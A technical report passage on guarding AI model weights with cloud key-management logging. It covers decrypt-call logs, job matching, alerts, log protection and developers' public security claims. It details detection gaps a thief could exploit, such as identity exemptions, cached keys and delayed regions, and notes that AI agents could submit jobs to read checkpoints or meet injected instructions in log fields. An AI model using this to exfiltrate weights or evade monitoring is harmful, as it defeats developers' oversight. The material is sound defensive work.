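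AWS rightly leaves the wrapped and unwrapped data keys out of the record, so calls for two different shards look identical unless the labels include each file's name or path. The record also doesn't show how much data the key can decrypt. A call that unlocks one 6.8 GB shard produces the same entry as a call that unlocks 2 TB of inference weights. The program uses the plaintext outside the KMS, so an investigator has to check network and machine logs to find out what it did.

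### What each provider logs by default

Only AWS records decrypt calls unless the customer says otherwise.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records decrypt calls by default | Yes | No | No |
| How a customer can leave them out | Exclude all KMS events, or all read events, from a trail | Keep data-read logging off, or exempt an identity | Keep audit logging off for the vault |
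| Records changes to key permissions | By default, but excluding all KMS events drops these too | Always | Automatically |
| Caller in the KMS log when the storage service decrypts | The reader | The storage service's agent | The storage account's identity |
| Caller in the KMS log with client-side encryption | The reader | The reader | The reader |

#### AWS

A trail is a CloudTrail setting that delivers event records to a bucket, where the customer can keep them. AWS lets customers exclude KMS events from a trail because there can be so many of them. Turning the exclusion off later doesn't add records of the excluded events to the trail.

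A trail that logs only write events records every policy change but no decrypt calls, and this setting is easier to miss than one that excludes KMS events. According to AWS's *Logging management events* (2025), encryption, decryption and data-key requests typically account for more than 99 per cent of KMS events, and CloudTrail classes them as reads. AWS suggests logging only write events to customers who want to drop this volume but still see operations such as deleting a key. An auditor who checks only whether the trail excludes KMS events would find that it doesn't, and could wrongly conclude that the logging was complete.

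Developers usually exclude KMS events from a trail to reduce cost. A workshop write-up on AWS re:Post recommends excluding all KMS read events "if they are not required". If AWS charges about $2 per 100,000 records for a second trail, logging the 15 million daily calls from S3 range reads there would add $9,000 a month, compared with $1,350 for the calls themselves. With client-side encryption and one data key per file, a second trail would add about $77. A developer should therefore keep one complete trail and remove KMS reads only from the others.

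CloudTrail also keeps an event history of the past 90 days. According to an answer in AWS re:Post's *kms events are not being excluded form cloudtrail management events*, customers can't exclude KMS events from this history. A team that finds a gap in its trail before the missing events are 90 days old may be able to recover them from the history.

#### Google Cloud

Data Access audit logs are off by default for nearly all Google Cloud services, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*. To log decrypt calls to the KMS, the customer has to turn on the "data read" type. Google Cloud says this type covers ordinary decryption and decapsulation with ML-KEM. It also covers encryption, so the customer can't use it to log decryption without also logging encryption.

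Customers can also exempt particular identities from logging. A thief would most like to use the inference servers' identity, which is also the most tempting one to exempt because it makes the most calls.

If Cloud Storage does the decryption, the reader's name is in the storage log instead. But Google Cloud removes the name and network address from that log when a logged-in user downloads through a browser outside Google's console. A developer who wants to attribute every read should allow only programs to download checkpoints.

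#### Azure

Azure records management operations automatically, but the customer has to turn on logging of key use, according to Azure's *Audit Key Vault Data Access*. The setting applies to one vault at a time, so a new model's vault may not log key use. A company-wide policy can turn on this logging for new vaults.

*Cloud forensics* (Dreymann, Azed and P., 2025) describes cases from Microsoft's incident response team in which attackers specifically targeted Key Vault, and warns that without logs it is hard to tell which secrets they reached. A company without those logs has to treat everything the stolen identity could access as compromised. For a model developer, that could mean every checkpoint encrypted under the vault's keys.

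Dreymann and colleagues don't estimate how many customers leave the logs off or how often the logs reveal a theft. Their cases are good evidence that the problem occurs, but they don't show how common it is among AI developers.

### Matching each call to a job

To find what caused each decrypt call, a developer has to combine the KMS log with two other records. The storage log lists which files each identity downloaded. The records of the job scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, list which jobs should have been running.

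By default, CloudTrail records changes to an S3 bucket but not requests for the files inside it, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, so an administrator has to turn on logging for those requests first. A sample record from AWS includes the file's name, the wrapping key and the number of bytes sent, a measure of volume that the KMS record lacks.

With client-side encryption on AWS, the matching could work like this:

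1. The launcher gives each job an ID. When it obtains credentials for the job, it uses that ID as the session name.
2. The scheduler records the ID, the role, the machines, the start and end times, the checkpoint that the job may load, and who approved the job.
3. For each decrypt record, a matching program looks up the session name in the scheduler's record.
4. It checks that the role, time, network address and labels agree with that job.
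5. It counts the job's successful calls and compares the total with the number of wrapped data keys in the checkpoint.
6. It finds the same session in the storage log and checks which files it downloaded and how many bytes it received.

The session name is necessary because the encryption context can't identify the reader. A job has to repeat the labels that the writer chose, so it can't add its own name. AWS suggests using SageMaker's job labels to determine which job made a call, but when rl-07 resumes from rl-06's checkpoint, the record contains rl-06's label. A reviewer who matched by label alone would attribute the call to rl-06, which had already finished.

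Only the launcher should be able to assume the reader roles. Otherwise, a thief could use the session name of a real job and make decrypt calls that appear to come from that job. Credentials that a virtual machine obtains through its attached role normally have the machine's ID as their session name, so the scheduler has to record that ID as well.

For downloads through S3, the matching program has to take the network address from the storage log.

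Azure offers a more direct way to connect the records, because a program can send Key Vault an ID of its choice with each request and Microsoft includes that ID in the log. The launcher could give each job its own ID. The caller's identity is harder to extract. Tracebit's *Azure detection engineering log idiosyncrasies you should know about* reports that Azure puts it in different fields for different operations, so a program that checks only one field could fail to recognise a legitimate job.

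Google's records have a field for context that the caller supplies. Google is moving this field, so a matching program should check both the old and new locations for now.

### One stolen copy among 128,000 calls

In the trillion-parameter example, inference servers start 500 times a day and unwrap 256 data keys at each start, making 128,000 decrypt calls a day. A thief who used the inference role's credentials to decrypt a complete copy would add 256 calls, raising that day's total by 0.2 per cent.

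No sensible threshold would catch this. An alarm set at 10 per cent above normal would miss 50 stolen copies a day, and a more careful statistical threshold wouldn't help much. If server starts were independent of each other, the daily count would typically vary by about 22 (the square root of 500), or 5,700 calls. Real starts cluster because a software update restarts many servers together, so the true variation would be larger.

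CloudTrail Insights, AWS's built-in detector for unusual rates of calls and errors, is also a poor fit. It measures call rates from write events, and Decrypt calls count as reads, so it would probably miss a surge in them, though it could detect a surge in errors.

Matching decrypt calls to jobs finds the theft because it doesn't depend on the total number of calls. The scheduler lists 500 server starts, but the log has 501 groups of 256 calls. The extra group has a session name that belongs to no job, or comes from a machine that wasn't starting a server. A thief who unwraps one key a day to avoid attention still leaves an unmatched call every day.

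If the thief copies a real server's credentials and makes the calls from that server, the session name, role and address all match. A reviewer can still detect the theft because the job has 512 successful calls instead of the expected 256.

Matching decrypt calls to the scheduler's job records can't detect two kinds of intrusion. An intruder who copies the weights from a server's memory after a normal start makes no extra calls. An intruder who controls the launcher can start an additional server, whose calls will match the job that the intruder created. The scheduler's record is therefore only as reliable as the process for approving jobs.

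### When a single call opens the whole model

A stolen copy adds one more start in 500, so it raises the number of calls by 0.2 per cent regardless of how many data keys the model uses. But the number of data keys does affect how much reviewers can learn from the records.

| Arrangement | Normal calls a day | Calls for one stolen copy | What the KMS log can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data key per file | 128,000 | 256 | Which files the thief can open, if the labels include their names |
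| One data key per model | 500 | 1 | One call without a job |
| S3, one call per range | About 15 million | About 29,800 | Every range request, in the reader's name |
| S3 with Bucket Keys | Far fewer | Possibly none | The role's first read, with the bucket's address instead of the file's |
| A data key copied from a server's memory | No change | None | Nothing |

With one data key per model, a single call is still suspicious if no job was running. The number of calls is much less helpful when they come from a real job. Two calls from one server could mean a theft, or a program that lost its connection and tried again. The developer also can't tell from the log whether the caller then read one file or all 256.

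If the storage log is on, it can fill this gap, so one data key per model is still reasonable for inference weights. A developer who doesn't want to keep that log could use one data key per file instead, which costs about $11 more a month in KMS calls.

Using a copied or cached data key creates no decrypt record, so reviewers should also check that every download of an encrypted file belongs to a job, even if the KMS log has no decrypt call for it. A download without a decrypt call may be harmless, because a job may have cached the key. It may also come from someone with a leaked data key, or from someone collecting encrypted files in the hope of breaking the key wrapping later.

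A server that starts without making any decrypt calls is also worth investigating, because it most likely loaded the weights from a plaintext copy on its local disk. The log can therefore help a developer find copies that the key policy doesn't protect.

### Events that need an immediate alert

Job matching can run every few minutes. Some events are rare and serious enough to alert someone without waiting for it.

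| Event | What to look for on AWS | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown identity | A successful decrypt call by a role that isn't on the list of readers | Someone added a role and forgot the list |
| Wrong context | An error that the ciphertext or its labels are invalid | Someone renamed a file |
| Run of denials | Several access-denied errors from one identity within minutes | A new job lacks permission |
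| Changed policy | PutKeyPolicy with no approved proposal | An engineer made an emergency fix |
| New grant | CreateGrant for an unexpected recipient | A new managed service |
| Changed logging setting | PutEventSelectors, StopLogging or DeleteTrail | Someone was trying to reduce the bill |

The corrected key policy denies decryption to everyone except the listed readers. If any other identity makes a successful decrypt call, the policy has changed or never worked, so even one such call justifies paging someone at night.

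An encryption context error deserves more attention than an ordinary denial because it can mean that a caller with permission for one run tried to decrypt another run's data key using the first run's label. A legitimate job should almost never cause this error, because its software reads the labels and the wrapped key from the same place.

Alerts on grants need a list of expected recipients. For SageMaker's reinforcement learning jobs, the record lists "job.sagemaker.amazonaws.com" as the recipient, so the alert can ignore these grants when they match an approved job.

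#### Denials that don't appear in the key's account

Keeping the wrapping keys in a separate account complicates the alert on denials. AWS records a successful call from another account in both accounts, with a shared ID linking the entries, but records an access-denied call only in the caller's account. The account that holds the keys would therefore have no record of an attacker using a stolen training role to try one key after another.

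AWS records a denied decrypt call in the log of the account that made it, so the developer has to collect denials from every account in the organisation. The developer cannot see denied calls from accounts outside the organisation, but this is tolerable because those calls failed.

A network endpoint can also reject a call before it reaches the KMS. CloudTrail can record these rejections as a separate kind of event, but AWS's *Logging network activity events* says that the customer must turn this on and pay extra. The logging would be worth paying for on the inference servers' endpoint, where almost all traffic should be legitimate and a rejection probably means something is wrong.

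AWS says only that CloudTrail logs failed calls "in some scenarios", so an absence of denials in the log is weak evidence that nobody has tried to decrypt a checkpoint without permission.

#### Alerts on Azure and Google Cloud

Dreymann and colleagues publish an Azure query that groups failed requests by network address to find callers who try several vaults. It returns only callers who also tried to list secrets or certificates. A thief who already knows the wrapping key's name could skip that step and unwrap data keys directly, so a developer should rewrite the query to cover key operations.

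They also warn that misuse can look like ordinary use, because attackers perform the same operations as legitimate users. They suggest looking for unusual addresses and access patterns. That is sensible for human users, whose habits are irregular. Jobs that load checkpoints run on a schedule, so a developer can be stricter and check whether each call had a reason.

On Google Cloud, turning off the logs requires changing the project's permissions policy, and Google always records that change. The security company Permiso found that the evidence of a removed logging setting appears only in a field that Google has marked as obsolete. An alert that ignores this field would detect a policy change but not show that it had stopped the logs. A developer should test the alert by turning off logging for a project that contains nothing valuable.

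### Late records and false alarms

A log of decrypt calls usually arrives too late to stop a fast theft. AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files* gives an average delivery time of about five minutes, which is not guaranteed.

In *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, Cox (2023) measured CloudTrail's delivery delay for a week in his own company's accounts. The average was about two and a half minutes, and 99 per cent of records arrived within just over five minutes. Fewer than one in 3,000 took over ten minutes, but the slowest took more than 16 hours. The figures are three years old and come from one company, so other customers may see different delays.

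On average, the first record of a theft would therefore arrive about when a thief with a 100-gigabit connection finished copying the inference weights.

Limits on outgoing traffic change this by leaving time to act on an alert from the log, and both the log and the limits are much weaker alone. Under the limits in the earlier example, an intruder who controlled 500 servers would need about 28 hours to send out the full weights. If an alert led someone to cut off those servers after ten minutes, the intruder would have about 12 GB, or 0.6 per cent of the model.

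Cox also found that in a little-used region, almost every record took five minutes to arrive. He said he would choose such a region if he wanted to delay detection. A second region that holds a backup wrapping key fits that description. No job should use the key except in a drill or an outage, so the developer can set an alert on any use of it.

By Cox's figures, up to 43 records would arrive more than ten minutes late at 128,000 calls a day. Late records shouldn't cause false alarms by themselves, because the scheduler already has an entry for the job, but they may make the count for a recent job too low. The program should therefore raise an alarm about surplus calls immediately, wait before reporting missing ones, and repeat the whole comparison the next day. CloudTrail can also deliver the same record twice, so the program should discard any record whose event ID it has already counted.

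Most false alarms would probably come from jobs missing from the scheduler's records, such as when an engineer starts a server by hand to test something or a repair script restarts a job without registering it. If this happened in just 1 per cent of starts, the security team would get five false alarms a day and would soon treat all alarms as noise. Loosening the threshold would hide real thefts along with the false alarms. It is better to stop jobs from starting outside the scheduler and to give engineers a quick way to register a test.

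Until that works, the team can rank the alerts by urgency. An unmatched call needs review overnight if it comes from an unfamiliar address or is followed by 256 downloads. Other unmatched calls from known servers can wait until morning.

### Protecting the logs from administrators

A dishonest key administrator who can also stop the logging could add a reader, copy the weights and remove the reader without leaving a useful record. On AWS, stopping the logging requires permission to change the CloudTrail trail's settings. CloudTrail records that change, so an alert can catch it if someone other than the administrator receives the alert.

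The developer should send the logs to an account that neither key administrators nor training engineers control. An organisation-wide policy can stop everyone else from changing or deleting the trail. A retention lock on the bucket, like the one for checkpoints, can stop people from deleting the log files.

AWS can also check whether anyone has altered or deleted a log file since CloudTrail delivered it. The check can't detect records that CloudTrail never delivered, such as KMS reads that the trail was set to exclude. A test job that makes one decrypt call every hour can reveal such gaps, since a missing record means something is wrong with the logging.

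AWS's *Encrypting CloudTrail log files, digest files, and event data stores* describes how customers can encrypt the log files under their own wrapping key. Anyone reading the logs then needs permission to decrypt them, which helps keep the labels and the pattern of activity private. The logs need a different wrapping key from the checkpoints, with different administrators, because an administrator who could disable the logs' key could stop investigators from reading them.

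On Google Cloud, an organisation can turn on data-access logs for all of its projects. A project can't turn these logs off, but it can still exempt additional identities from them. An administrator of the training project could exempt the evaluation job's identity, then use that identity to decrypt checkpoints without leaving a record. The alert on logging changes must therefore cover new exemptions.

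On Azure, the customer is responsible for the storage account that holds the logs and for deciding who can delete them. Storing the logs in the same account as the checkpoints would be a mistake, because an intruder who controlled that account could take the weights and delete the evidence.

Storing a year of logs would cost less than $2 a month, since 128,000 records a day at about 1.5 KB each come to 70 GB a year before compression. Companies often discover a theft long after it happened, so it makes sense to keep the logs for as long as the weights are valuable.

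### AI agents working under a job's identity

An AI agent that runs evaluations or repairs failed training jobs may use the same role as the job it is working on. If it does, the decrypt record shows the role but not whether a scheduled program or an agent made the call, or which person gave the agent its task.

Giving each agent task its own session name solves part of this. AWS also has a "source identity" field that records the person or program behind a session. According to AWS, once the field is set, it stays the same if the session assumes another role. This suits agents, which may assume several roles in one task.

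AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* warns that AWS doesn't control the source identity value, and that customers must make sure they can control it. The launcher should set the value before the agent starts, and the agent shouldn't be able to obtain credentials in any other way. If the agent could set the value, it could name someone else by mistake or because it had been manipulated.

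Matching decrypt calls to scheduled jobs is also less reliable if agents can create jobs. An agent could submit an evaluation job in order to inspect a checkpoint, and every decrypt call would match an entry in the scheduler. The scheduler should record that an agent made the request and limit which checkpoints the agent can name. A person or a fixed rule should approve any job that uses the final weights. A fixed rule is more practical for routine work, since an agent may submit hundreds of jobs in a night.

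Another difficulty is that an agent that receives an access-denied error may retry with a different role, key or file, which looks exactly like an intruder exploring the system. Alerts should still cover agents, because an intruder who took over an agent would benefit from an exemption. The alert could pause the agent's session after a few denials. Pausing an evaluation does little harm, and someone can read the agent's log to find out what it was trying to do.

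An AI model could also help review the decrypt records, and it could be good at explaining unmatched calls. But callers choose some of the text in those records, such as session names and the description of their software, so an attacker could put instructions to the model there. Ordinary code should still do the matching, and the model shouldn't be able to dismiss an alert.

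## Judging what AI developers say about encrypted weights

Any developer that keeps checkpoints on AWS, Google Cloud or Azure can truthfully say that its weights are encrypted at rest, because all three encrypt stored files by default. A regulator, investor or customer learns very little from this, because it would be true even if every engineer in the company could download the weights. Outsiders need to know who can decrypt the weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic have only partly disclosed publicly.

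### Questions for an outside assessor

These five questions separate encryption at rest from a working access control:

| Question | A worrying answer | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Whose identity does the KMS check? | The storage service's | A test download by an identity that can read the storage but has no rights to the key |
| Who can change the key policy? | Someone who can also read the weights | Everyone who can change the policy or the reader roles, and the approvals for recent changes |
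| How long do programs and services cache keys? | Nobody has measured it | A test in which a role loses its right to decrypt and keeps trying until it fails |
| Does the developer log every decrypt call? | Yes, but nobody compares the log with the jobs | Yesterday's calls, with the job behind each one |
| Which plaintext copies exist? | None | A list of caches, converted copies and exports, with the readers of each |

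"None" is a worrying answer to the last question because every running inference server has the weights in memory. A developer who gives that answer probably hasn't looked. The assessor can't prove that a list of copies is complete, but can search the company's storage and disks for files about the size of a model or its shards.

If the KMS checks only the storage service, the assessor should also ask who can change the storage permissions.

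The questions also apply to any company that hosts the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical essay, argues that a developer's weight security is no better than that of its compute providers. A key policy doesn't remove this dependence if one cloud company runs the KMS, the storage and the servers.

### OpenAI's statements

OpenAI described its research clusters, which ran on Azure, in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). Staff needed approval from several people to access a storage account with sensitive weights, and their access expired unless it was renewed. OpenAI also used key management services, but it described them as a place to store credentials and other secrets, not as a control on the weights.

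That isn't necessarily a weakness. If OpenAI relied on Azure's own encryption, the storage permission determined who could read the weights, and OpenAI required approval for that permission.

The approval process was for researchers and developers. Training and evaluation jobs can't wait for a person to approve each checkpoint load, so an intruder who took over one of these jobs might never need approval. OpenAI used role-based rules to limit what programs could do, but didn't describe the rules for jobs that read weights. It also allowed exceptions to its controls, using other safeguards instead.

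On 28 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" an internal research model "from research access". If the model was on Azure, its files were already encrypted by default, so "encrypted" presumably refers to something more. The most natural reading is that OpenAI encrypted the weights under a key that researchers can't use. That would restrict access to the model, provided no researcher or job had kept an earlier copy. OpenAI didn't say who could still decrypt the model.

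Ten days later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its more capable models. It paused any internal work on Astra, then an upcoming model, that didn't yet meet the stricter requirements. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it added that it had reduced standing privileges and was improving its collection of security logs. These changes are useful, and pausing work is some evidence that the company took them seriously. But an outsider can't tell from either post whether the new encryption changed who could read a checkpoint.

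### Anthropic's statements

Anthropic has described how it controls access to its weights but has published very little about its encryption keys. Under the system in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically. Encryption appears only as one item in a list of network security measures.

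Companies that host Anthropic's models must have equivalent controls, including role-based access, audit logs and approval of access to model deployments. This requirement partly answers the essay's criticism, though an outsider would need evidence from the hosts to know whether they comply.

In February 2026, Anthropic listed ten notable security controls in its *Risk Report* (2026). None of them is encryption or key management. That doesn't mean the weights are unencrypted, because the list is a selection. Several of the ten controls would support a key policy:

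- A second employee approves requests for access to weights.
- Privileged cloud identities have to log in again every hour.
- Sensitive resources reject requests from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials.
- Cloud policies prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter.

The hourly login limits how long stolen credentials work, but at 100 gigabits a second, a thief could copy the 2 TB of inference weights in the trillion-parameter example 22 times in an hour. The login rule therefore depends heavily on the network rule and on limits to outgoing traffic.

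Anthropic doesn't claim that these protections stop "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. That includes every employee eligible to use the two-person approval system, though the approval requirement may still stop a dishonest employee. Anthropic also doesn't claim to stop governments that use new chains of unknown software flaws.

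The August 2026 report covers the same ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Readers therefore know that more than half the controls have caveats, but not whether the approval system has one.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. The automated accounts matter because programs load most checkpoints. Anthropic gave no figures, so the reduction could be from 1,000 accounts to 900 or from 1,000 to 10.

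### Anthropic's limits on outgoing traffic

Anthropic regards its bandwidth limits, which make the weights slow to steal because they are so large, as its most unusual control. In May 2025 it called the first version preliminary, but hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that even an attacker who had already broken into much of the company would find it very difficult to steal weights undetected. By the end of August 2026, its computing clusters also blocked all outgoing traffic by default.

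To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out where its data was going, which it says improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It also saw the limits as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection. By May 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it doubted that such isolation would be feasible within one or two years.

Anthropic's published accounts don't give its limits on outbound data. To judge those limits, an assessor would need to know how much data can leave by all routes combined and the size of the smallest useful copy of the weights.

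At 4 bits per weight, the trillion-parameter model takes 500 GB. If the security team needs a day to stop a theft, the total limit on outgoing data has to be below 500 GB a day, or about 6 MB a second. The 500 inference servers in the earlier example send about 20 MB a second in ordinary answers to users. A limit high enough to allow that traffic would not give the team a full day, so it would have to respond within hours. An assessor should therefore ask how quickly the team responded in its last drill.

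### What guidance and European rules require

Level 3 on RAND's 2024 scale is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups, and level 4 is meant to stop most operations by capable governments. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders, so it claims somewhat less than full level 3 protection. Yet the commentator thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's own policy names RAND's level 4 in its recommendations for the industry. According to rud.is, Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable governments.

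In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from five countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. This non-binding guidance advises organisations to encrypt stored weights and keep the encryption keys in a hardware security module. A developer can meet this advice with a cloud KMS even if every job in the company may use the key.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, is more specific. Its main requirements for unreleased weights are:

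| Subject | Wording | Effect on a key policy |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate" | Default cloud encryption may be enough for storage |
| Strength | "at least 256-bit security" | AES-256 qualifies; 3,072-bit RSA, usually rated at 128 bits, does not |
| Keys | "encryption keys stored securely on a Trusted Platform Module" | Describes a chip in one machine, not a central KMS |
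| Decryption | "only decrypted for legitimate use to non-persistent memory" | Rules out plaintext caches on disk |
| Access | "explicitly authorising only required software and persons" | Covers jobs as well as people |

The requirement to use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is awkward for a developer with a KMS. A TPM can keep a key from leaving a machine, but it doesn't give the company a central policy or log, and someone who controls the machine may be able to use the key without anyone else noticing. A developer who follows the wording literally could therefore end up with less control over who decrypts the weights. Because the code lists the TPM as a means of preventing unauthorised access, a developer could reasonably argue that a hardware-backed KMS achieves the same aim.

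The access rule also suits people better than programs. Developers must enforce it through multi-factor authentication and review it at least every six months. A training job can't type a code or touch a security key, so the nearest equivalent is attestation of its software. The review interval could leave an unneeded right to decrypt in place for half a year.

Other parts of the code help with the assessor's questions. Signatories must keep a register of every device and location that stores weights. They must also run background checks on people who could get access to the weights or the systems that manage that access, which would include key administrators. But these measures don't require a developer to separate key administrators from readers, limit how long programs cache keys, or match decrypt calls to jobs. A company could follow them while its storage service decrypted the weights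 for every reader.

The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gave 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Act is binding and requires adequate cybersecurity for the models that pose the greatest risks, but it doesn't specify how to manage keys. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code may still shape expectations for developers worldwide. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta declined. An outsider can therefore ask those four how they meet the code's requirements on keys.

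Britain's code is less demanding. *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the requirement as "proportionate protection" for confidential weights. This code is voluntary too, according to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025).

### What remains unknown

Here is how far the two companies' statements answer the five questions:

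| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Whose identity the KMS checks | No answer | No answer |
| Who can change access | Several people approve access to storage and changes to infrastructure code | A second employee approves access to weights; some details redacted |
| How long access or cached keys last | Permissions expire after an unstated time; no answer on caches | Privileged logins last an hour; no answer on caches |
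| Whether someone reviews every decrypt call | Details of detection withheld | Central logs with automated searches for anomalies; no answer on decrypt calls |
| Which plaintext copies exist | No answer | Restrictions on where people can store weights; no list of copies |

A developer's silence about a control isn't evidence that the control exists or that it's missing, so an outsider shouldn't give credit for it. OpenAI, for example, could encrypt every checkpoint on the client side and consider the fact too dull to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen to withhold some details, such as OpenAI's methods of detection and Anthropic's caveats. An outsider can't tell from their statements whether they also withheld the identity that the KMS checks or never thought to mention it.

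### Secrecy and outside audit

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. Anthropic's roadmap gives two: protecting intellectual property and not telling attackers too much about its current defences. A thief who knew the exact traffic limit could stay just below it, and one who knew the approvers' names could send them convincing fake requests. A list of plaintext copies would help a thief even more, because it would show the easiest target.

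Secrecy is less useful for the first question, because an intruder with stolen storage credentials will learn from the first download whose right to decrypt the KMS checks. Anthropic also gives the unredacted roadmap to all full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company, so an attacker who recruits one employee could read it. The redactions mainly hinder less capable attackers, who are the ones Anthropic says it can stop.

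Audits help because companies can be wrong about their own controls. From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from Anthropic's contractors ran without the filters meant to block dangerous biology questions. The Next Web reported the lapse in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to rud.is, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. The lapse didn't involve model weights, but leaving decrypt calls out of a KMS log could similarly hide a theft of weights.

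Outside reviewers have found problems at Anthropic. The company said that audits of its first design for the 2025 controls led to important suggestions for improvement. In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used non-public material to review the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its finding of very low risk. This shows that a reviewer with access to private evidence can publicly disagree with the company. It doesn't show that the weights are poorly protected, because METR wasn't reviewing security.

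OpenAI has had a security consultancy try to break into its research environment. Such a test is valuable, but a failed break-in doesn't show who can change a key policy or how long a job can keep reading the weights after its access is revoked. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives oversight of safeguards to company leaders and a board committee, who could commission tests of these controls but aren't outsiders.

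The EU code's main provision for outside security reviews applies "if internal expertise is inadequate", which weakens it by leaving a developer to judge its own competence. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal, classifies theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. This is sensible, but an assessor needs to find security weaknesses before a theft happens.

Audits also have drawbacks. An assessor who collects several developers' secrets becomes an attractive target for attackers. The assessor can reduce this risk by watching the developer run the tests and taking away no logs or configuration files. Someone could also change the key policy the day after the review, so the developer can repeat the tests automatically every day and let the assessor check the results at random.

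Anthropic showed the redacted passages of its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) to METR and an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. The same compromise between secrecy and audit would suit a review of key policies. The assessor could see everything, keep the traffic limits and approvers' names private, and publish whether an identity without rights to the key managed to read a checkpoint.
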